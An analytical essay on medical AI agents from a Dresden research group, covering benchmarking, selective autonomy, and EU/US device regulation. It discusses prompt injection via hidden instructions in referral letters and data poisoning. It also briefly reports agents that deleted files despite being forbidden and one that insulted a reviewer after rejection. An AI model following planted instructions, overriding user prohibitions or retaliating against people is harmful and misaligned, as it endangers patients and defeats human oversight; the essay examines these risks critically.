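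The hospital has to pay for the hardware. Zhang and colleagues used powerful NVIDIA processors and ran every case five times, which took about five times as much computing. The hospital also has to install security updates, control access and watch for intruders, which a cloud provider would otherwise largely do. A large university hospital can probably manage this, but a small one may end up with a system less secure than the cloud service it avoided.

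Running a model locally does not protect it from prompt injection either, because it still reads any malicious instruction in a referral letter. Agreement among the five runs might not reveal the attack, since all five would read the same instruction and could all follow it. The group has not yet tested this. The MIRA study did include injection attacks, but they targeted the simulated patient, to test whether it would give away the diagnosis. MIRA itself ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that hidden instructions had misled in the 2025 oncology study.

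### Judging the whole path to a diagnosis

Kather and his co-authors have argued that a correct final diagnosis is not enough to judge a medical AI agent. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, July 2026), which Kather conceived and supervised and Silas Ruhrberg Estévez drafted, they want tests to examine every step an agent takes. The tests would check whether the agent chose sensible actions at the right time, avoided unsafe steps such as prescribing without checking for contraindications, and avoided wasting tests or money. They also want experts to define a range of good practice for each case, because doctors can often treat the same patient in several acceptable ways.

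Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also warn that tools alone do not make an agent reliable. They report that evaluations of agent systems found only modest gains over the underlying models and much higher resource use. One of their sources is the group's own *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, which tested Manus and OpenManus.

By this standard, the group's own studies are incomplete. The MIRA study examined tests, procedures and prescriptions, but mostly compared them with what one hospital did rather than with a range of good practice. The local study focused on the diagnosis and the written reasoning. Its sorting method has the same gap, because five runs can agree on the right diagnosis even if each skipped a safety check.

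Even with better scoring, a simulation on past records would not be patient care. The simulated patient's history came from a discharge summary, which a doctor usually writes once the diagnosis is known. Radiologists had already interpreted the scans, so the agent only had to read their reports. A simulated patient also doesn't deteriorate after a wrong prescription. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that real patients speak less clearly than simulated ones, but argue that this difference affected MIRA and the doctors equally. That is doubtful, because language models are best at working from text, while the doctors lost the chance to see and examine the patient.

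Outside experts raised similar objections. Kerstin Denecke, a digital health researcher at Bern University of Applied Sciences, said in The Star's *Medical chatbots are here* that clinical decisions require understanding the individual patient as well as following guidelines. She also called for representative studies of the risks. Robert Ranisch, a medical ethicist in Potsdam, praised the MIRA study's method but noted that many promising systems had failed when used with real patients, incomplete data and different IT systems. The health economist Reinhard Busse said that good decisions in a simulation do not prove that care will improve or costs will fall.

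Neither these objections nor the simulations show whether MIRA would work on a ward. Both teams call for prospective studies, which follow new patients. A hospital could first run the agent alongside its doctors without showing them the output, then compare the results. This would test the agent on real, incomplete data with little risk to patients.

### Does selective autonomy leave the decision with doctors?

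When the oncology agent appeared in 2025, Kather said that doctors should keep full authority over final decisions, according to TU Dresden. In September 2026 he told the university that the goal was selective autonomy, that these systems should never completely take over decision-making, and that people would always remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment.

These statements are hard to reconcile. In the simulated sorting, the agent took over the diagnostic decision for 272 patients, and nobody reviewed the three diagnoses it got wrong. Kather could reply that people still choose the threshold and monitor the system, so they remain in charge overall. This is coherent, but it means doctors control the sorting rule rather than the decision about each patient.

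In EKFZ for Digital Health's *AI agent MIRA*, Kather compares agents to an aircraft's autopilot and says the physician keeps ultimate responsibility. But a pilot stays in the cockpit and can take over at any moment, whereas under selective autonomy the doctor may never see the case.

The hospital could instead require a doctor to confirm every diagnosis. That would fit Kather's words better, but it would save less time and be open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answers unchecked. Kather's *AI Agents in Cancer Research and Oncology* lists this bias among the unsolved problems.

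Using agents for simpler tasks would avoid much of the conflict. Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to start with tasks such as compiling a patient's medication list or drafting requests to other departments, with a doctor reviewing the result. If a hospital lets an agent diagnose alone, doctors could check a random sample of its cases. Checking one in ten of the 272 patients would have meant reviewing about 27, with roughly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one of the three errors. Over time, such checks could reveal a rising error rate, but they would miss most individual mistakes.

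## How medical AI should be regulated and supervised

Kather and his co-authors want hospitals to set up teams to carry out the spot checks that autonomous agents would need. They want the authorities that decide whether hospitals may use such agents to enforce existing medical device law on LLMs and to change it where it does not fit agents. Much of the legal argument comes from Stephen Gilbert, professor of medical device regulatory science at the same Dresden centre as Kather, with Kather as a co-author.

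### The risks and who should watch for them

The group's broadest account of the dangers is *Safety and security of large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review in *Nature*. Jan Clusmann is the first of its fifteen authors and Kather is the last. According to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine*, they conclude that clinics are adopting LLMs faster than anyone is building systems to oversee them.

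The review separates security risks, where someone interferes with a system, from faults in the model itself. Security risks include prompt injection, weaknesses in a hospital's IT that expose patient data, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model misbehaves. The model's own faults include inventing facts and tending to go along with what the user seems to expect, so it may agree with a doctor who suggests the wrong diagnosis. Other risks arise from how the doctor and the model interact. A confident answer encourages the doctor to trust the model too much or strengthens a belief the doctor already held, and long, complicated exchanges can make the answers less reliable.

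A regulator can catch only some of these problems before a product goes on sale. Tests on standard cases can measure how often a model invents a dose, but not whether a doctor at the end of a night shift will still read its answers critically, or whether someone will later hide instructions for the model in a referral letter.

Approval also doesn't help when staff use unapproved products. The review describes "shadow use", in which clinicians turn to LLMs informally, often without official safeguards. If a doctor pastes a discharge letter into a public chatbot on a personal phone, patient data leaves the hospital and the hospital has no record of the answer. A ban would be hard to enforce. Offering staff an equally convenient approved tool would probably work better, which is another argument for the locally run models that Kather favours.

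Clusmann, Kather and their co-authors propose a local team in each institution to oversee its AI systems, and central units that collect incidents from many institutions and coordinate the response. They call these units Security Operations Centers, after the teams that watch company networks for intruders. A hospital that finds one missed tumour will probably put it down to ordinary error, but a centre that receives reports of ten, all on scans from the same outside practice, has reason to suspect tampering. However, the centre learns only what hospitals report. A hospital that fears lawsuits or bad publicity has a reason not to report incidents, and shadow use would hardly appear in the centre's data.

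The review also calls human oversight essential but lists overreliance as a risk, so a hospital can't treat a doctor's signature as proof that anyone checked the answer. The local team would have to measure how often doctors overrule the model when it is wrong, for example by adding known errors to a test set.

### What makes software a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation determine the intended purpose. Riskier devices face stricter rules, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organisation.

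American regulation also depends on a product's intended use, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that use from the product's design and the circumstances of its sale as well as from the maker's claims. Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals if they can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or software for patients.

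Suppose an app's terms of use say it provides only information, not medical advice. A user describes a pain that began around the navel, moved to the lower right of the abdomen and now comes with a fever. The app sensibly replies that this is probably appendicitis and that the user should go to hospital, but in doing so it makes a diagnosis despite its terms of use.

If the maker advertises the app as a way to find out what is causing your symptoms, the disclaimer is of little use, because the advertising is part of the intended purpose and describes a medical one. The case is much harder if the same reply comes from a general assistant that the company promotes for emails, recipes and homework. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that equipment that records brain activity is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. On that reasoning, two chatbots could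 give the same patient the same diagnosis and only one would be a medical device. The American test gives the FDA more room to disregard the disclaimer, since the agency can point to what the product was built to do.

Gilbert and Kather take a simpler position, which EKFZ for Digital Health sets out in *Safe use of large language models in medicine*. They hold that an application becomes a medical device under EU and US law as soon as it offers laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment. This is right for symptom apps, but for general assistants it reads more like a proposal for what the law should be, at least in Europe.

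### The call for enforcement

Gilbert had taken a stricter view before he and Kather wrote on the subject together. Gilbert, Hugh Harvey, Tom Melvin and others, but not Kather, wrote the 2023 *Nature Medicine* article *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices*. According to the summary in EKFZ for Digital Health's *Dangerous chatbots*, almost every medical use of an LLM requires regulatory control in the EU and the US. The American exemption does not apply because the models cannot explain their output well enough for a professional to check it. Gilbert and his co-authors held that no LLM at the time had the explainability, low bias and verifiable output that approval would require, though they described how developers might build one that did.

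Kather was third of four authors, and Gilbert last, on *A future role for health applications of large language models* (Freyer, Wiest and colleagues, 2024), which explains why such applications are difficult to approve. A maker has to show that a device performs consistently, but an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, gives little insight into how it reached an answer and sometimes invents facts. Companies had nevertheless put such applications on the market without approval. Freyer and colleagues want regulators to develop a framework suited to LLMs and, in the meantime, to enforce existing rules.

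They also predict that if regulators are afraid to act because large technology companies dominate the market, harm to laypeople will eventually force them to, and the backlash will damage useful applications too. A developer could accept this argument for enforcement, but it depends on the authorities picking the right targets. The clear cases are often small apps with reckless advertising, while far more people probably describe their symptoms to general chatbots, where the legal position is weakest.

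Companies have since launched products specifically for health questions, which are closer to the clear cases. In slides for a June 2026 talk, Freyer (2026) cited a test of triage advice from one of them, ChatGPT Health, under a heading that said benchmark performance is not the same as safety. The slide before it cited the group's own MIRA study.

### Why agents fit device law badly

AI agents raise a different problem, because developers who want to comply may have no workable way to do so. *Overcoming Regulatory Barriers to the Implementation of AI Agents in Healthcare* (2025), by Oscar Freyer, Sanddhya Jayabalan, Kather and Gilbert, examines this problem in *Nature Medicine*. According to TU Dresden's account of the paper, *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), lawmakers wrote device rules for products that perform one narrow task, stay the same after sale and leave a person in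 charge. Regulators have approved LLM applications with narrowly defined tasks, but agents have a broader scope, can change and act more independently.

The maker of a program that measures liver tumours on CT scans can state that purpose, test the program on a few hundred scans and submit the results. An agent such as MIRA, however, can order tests, prescribe drugs and admit patients in whatever sequence it selects, so no maker can test every sequence. The agent also has several parts, including a language model, image tools and a guideline database, and a change to any of them can alter what the whole system does. American law already lets makers agree changes with the FDA in advance, but only changes they can foresee and describe.

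Freyer and his co-authors discuss several remedies. The quickest is for regulators to extend enforcement discretion, under which they accept that a product is a medical device but choose not to enforce certain requirements. This can be reconciled with the 2024 paper's call for more enforcement if the authority publishes which requirements it will waive, for whom and on what conditions. Openly waiving some paperwork for an agent in a supervised hospital ward differs from ignoring an unapproved app that diagnoses laypeople.

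Regulators could also put some systems with a medical purpose in a new category outside device law. This looks like the riskiest of the quick options. Device law requires makers to report serious incidents and correct faults, so the new category would need its own duties to replace these.

For the medium term, the paper proposes adaptive regulation and voluntary alternative pathways, which a maker could choose instead of the usual route. The authority would rely less on a single decision before sale and more on data from actual use, and the rules and the product would be updated step by step. A maker that misbehaved would have to return to the usual route. Freyer and his co-authors consider these the most effective and realistic options, and expect that hospitals otherwise won't be able to make meaningful use of autonomous agents in the medium term.

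The weak point of an adaptive pathway is the quality of its data. A hospital can measure an agent's performance in use only if someone knows the right diagnosis. When an agent handles cases alone, its mistakes may never be recorded unless the hospital checks a sample or follows up the patients. The pathway would have to make such checks a condition of approval.

The long-term proposal is to treat agents more like doctors, who gain independence in stages as they show they can work safely. This suits a system whose tasks nobody can list in advance. But a software update can change an agent overnight, whereas a careful junior doctor will probably stay careful. A flawed agent also makes the same mistake in every hospital that runs it, not just in one department. An agent would therefore need a fresh examination after each major update.

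The paper gives less weight to regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority lets a company test a product under close supervision and adjusted rules. Sandboxes take too much of the authority's time to serve as a route for widespread use.

### Tying independence to evidence

An outside proposal makes the idea of staged independence more precise. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) define five levels of autonomy and assign a level to each action in a particular workflow, so one agent can have different levels for different actions. The table gives illustrative examples for a patient with suspected pneumonia.

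| Level | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Provide information | Shows the guideline on antibiotics |
| A1 | Give advice | Recommends a particular antibiotic |
| A2 | Act after a person confirms the case | Prepares the prescription for a doctor to release |
| A3 | Act alone within set limits | Prescribes from a fixed list without a doctor's release |
| A4 | Manage care and adapt it | Changes the treatment over several days |

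The step from A2 to A3 matters most here, because at A3 a person no longer authorises each case. If a hospital let an agent act on the diagnoses it kept under selective autonomy, those actions would be at A3 however often its five runs agreed. Agreement between runs might justify A3, but it doesn't lower the level. Liu and Liu want each permission to rest on evidence from the place where the system will be used, and the hospital to withdraw that permission when the conditions no longer hold. They add that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Their scheme still needs testing, including whether different people would assign the same action to the same level.

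### Where the rules are heading

Lawmakers and regulators have been loosening some requirements, but mostly not in the ways Freyer and his co-authors proposed. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, adds duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight for AI in many medical devices, originally from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties by up to a year. A month later it proposed simplifying the medical device rules and removing much of their overlap with the AI Act. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software for health professionals and expanded the range of products for which it does not intend to enforce device requirements.

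None of this amounts to an adaptive regulatory pathway for AI agents. The 2026 *Nature* review still criticised the rules as unsuited to software that keeps changing, and in November Liu and Liu described delegated clinical authority as unresolved.

A hospital in the EU that builds its own agent from an open-weight model may also qualify for lighter rules. Device law applies these to devices that health institutions make for their own use, provided that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs and that they don't pass the device on to another institution. This could help a university hospital such as Dresden's. A small hospital could not simply take over the finished system, and it may lack the staff to build and document its own.

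### Chatbots that act as therapists

*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, December 2025), another of the joint papers, returns to products for laypeople. It calls for LLMs that provide therapy-like functions to be regulated as medical devices because of what they do, whatever their makers call them, with standards for safety, transparency and accountability. In the rest of the title, a bot that also talks like a duck is "a medically regulated duck". Kather is the fourth of five authors and Gilbert the last.

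Ostermann and colleagues point to documented harms, including suicides. These cases fit the 2024 prediction that laypeople would be harmed if authorities hesitated. The cases don't show how often chatbots make people worse or how many people they help, and a chatbot's part in a death is difficult to establish.

The functional test is appealing because a person in crisis is unlikely to consult the terms of use. But it is hard to decide how far the test should reach, since a general assistant that comforts someone after a divorce is doing something both therapists and friends do. A workable rule would probably need narrower criteria, such as whether a chatbot claims to be a therapist, uses a recognised method like cognitive behavioural therapy, or keeps treating a user who has described symptoms of depression. Companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse all such conversations, which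 would leave some people with no one to talk to while they wait months for an appointment. Ostermann and colleagues ask for "pragmatic regulation", but its effects would depend largely on how regulators interpret "pragmatic".

### Too slow or too permissive?

According to a press text distributed by idw, a German science news service, researchers from Dresden, Leipzig, Marburg and Paris argue in *npj Precision Oncology* that rigid and slow approval conditions hold back AI in personalised cancer medicine. They want the requirements adapted. The harm they have in mind is real but hard to see, because incident reports don't include patients whom an unapproved tool would have helped.

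Only a small proportion of medical AI systems have formal approval, according to EKFZ for Digital Health. This is probably partly because approval takes too long and partly because companies ignore the law. Slow approval and weak enforcement both favour companies that don't apply for approval over those that do, so fixing only one would still leave honest developers at a disadvantage. This is the best argument for the combination that Kather and Gilbert propose.

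In May 2026 the German Medical Assembly, the annual parliament of the medical profession, called for more caution with AI agents. By 185 votes to 13, with 15 abstentions, it adopted the motion *Digitale KI-Agenten regulieren, bevor sie im Gesundheitswesen genutzt werden* ("Regulate digital AI agents before they are used in healthcare"; Streit, Bartels and colleagues, 2026). The text asks for somewhat less than the title. It calls on the health ministry, the national agency for digital health and the authorities for data protection and IT security to set out in detail what measures are necessary before agents take part in patient care.

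Streit and colleagues give two examples of agents that acted against people's wishes. One deleted files although its user had forbidden it, and continued after several requests to stop. Another set up a blog after its work was rejected and insulted the person who had rejected it. Neither incident involved patients, and two anecdotes can't show how common such behavior is, but they illustrate a kind of failure that a test of diagnostic accuracy would miss. An agent with access to patient records could diagnose correctly and still delete or alter data, so Streit and colleagues expect the protection of original data to need much more attention.

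Part of what the motion asks for is already law, since a company may not sell an agent for diagnosis in the EU without meeting the device rules. Kather and his co-authors also want rules in place, but they disagree with the motion's title about how much has to be settled first. Under an adaptive pathway, regulators admit a product on limited evidence and learn from its use, so some patients encounter the agent before its risks are well understood. That seems acceptable for reading or summarising records if a doctor checks the result. For prescribing without a doctor's approval, it is safer to settle the rules first, as the doctors propose. A hospital can first run the agent in the background and limit its access to the records without waiting for a new law.

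### Kather's statement against slowing AI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for better control and slower development of powerful AI models across the industry, and other heads of AI companies agreed. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, a collection of comments from nine researchers published on September 14, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) supported regulation and evaluation and considered the risks real but hard to measure.

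Kather took the opposite side the next day, in TU Dresden's announcement of the local diagnostic agent, saying that calls to slow AI development go in the wrong direction. He said that medicine is at the very beginning with AI, that systems like his group's agents are only now showing what is possible, and that patients have hardly benefited so far. He made these remarks while explaining why hospitals should control their own models and data, which he sees as a condition for developing medical AI responsibly in Europe.

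The case for slowing AI development starts with companies' limited ability to predict and control their most powerful models. Competition puts any company that waits alone at a disadvantage, which is why the call was for the whole industry to slow down. Nobody could undo a catastrophe caused by a future model, whereas slowing down would only delay most of AI's benefits. Some patients who could have been saved would die during that delay. Someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously can accept this and still think the delay is justified. The danger is hard to measure, which leaves doubt about how long to wait but doesn't make the danger small.

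Another argument for slowing AI is that slower releases would give medical researchers time to finish their trials. A proper trial with patients takes years, and companies replaced all four models in the 2025 oncology study soon after the group tested them. Kather has a good answer to this, since a hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes.

His point about patients is less convincing as a reply to the September call. Patients have hardly benefited, but his group's own results suggest that a lack of more powerful models is not the main cause, since MIRA did almost as well with models from 2024 as the local agent did with a much newer one. Both systems lack a trial on real patients, approval and a hospital ready to use them, and a pause in training the most powerful models would not delay any of these.

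A slowdown would have other drawbacks, since larger models did better on the difficult cases that Qiu and colleagues tested, and newer ones have become more resistant to prompt injection. The effect on Kather's programme would depend heavily on the terms. If the slowdown covered only the largest new models, his group could continue with the ones it has. If it restricted the release of open-weight models, hospitals would become more dependent on the outside providers he wants them to be able to do without.
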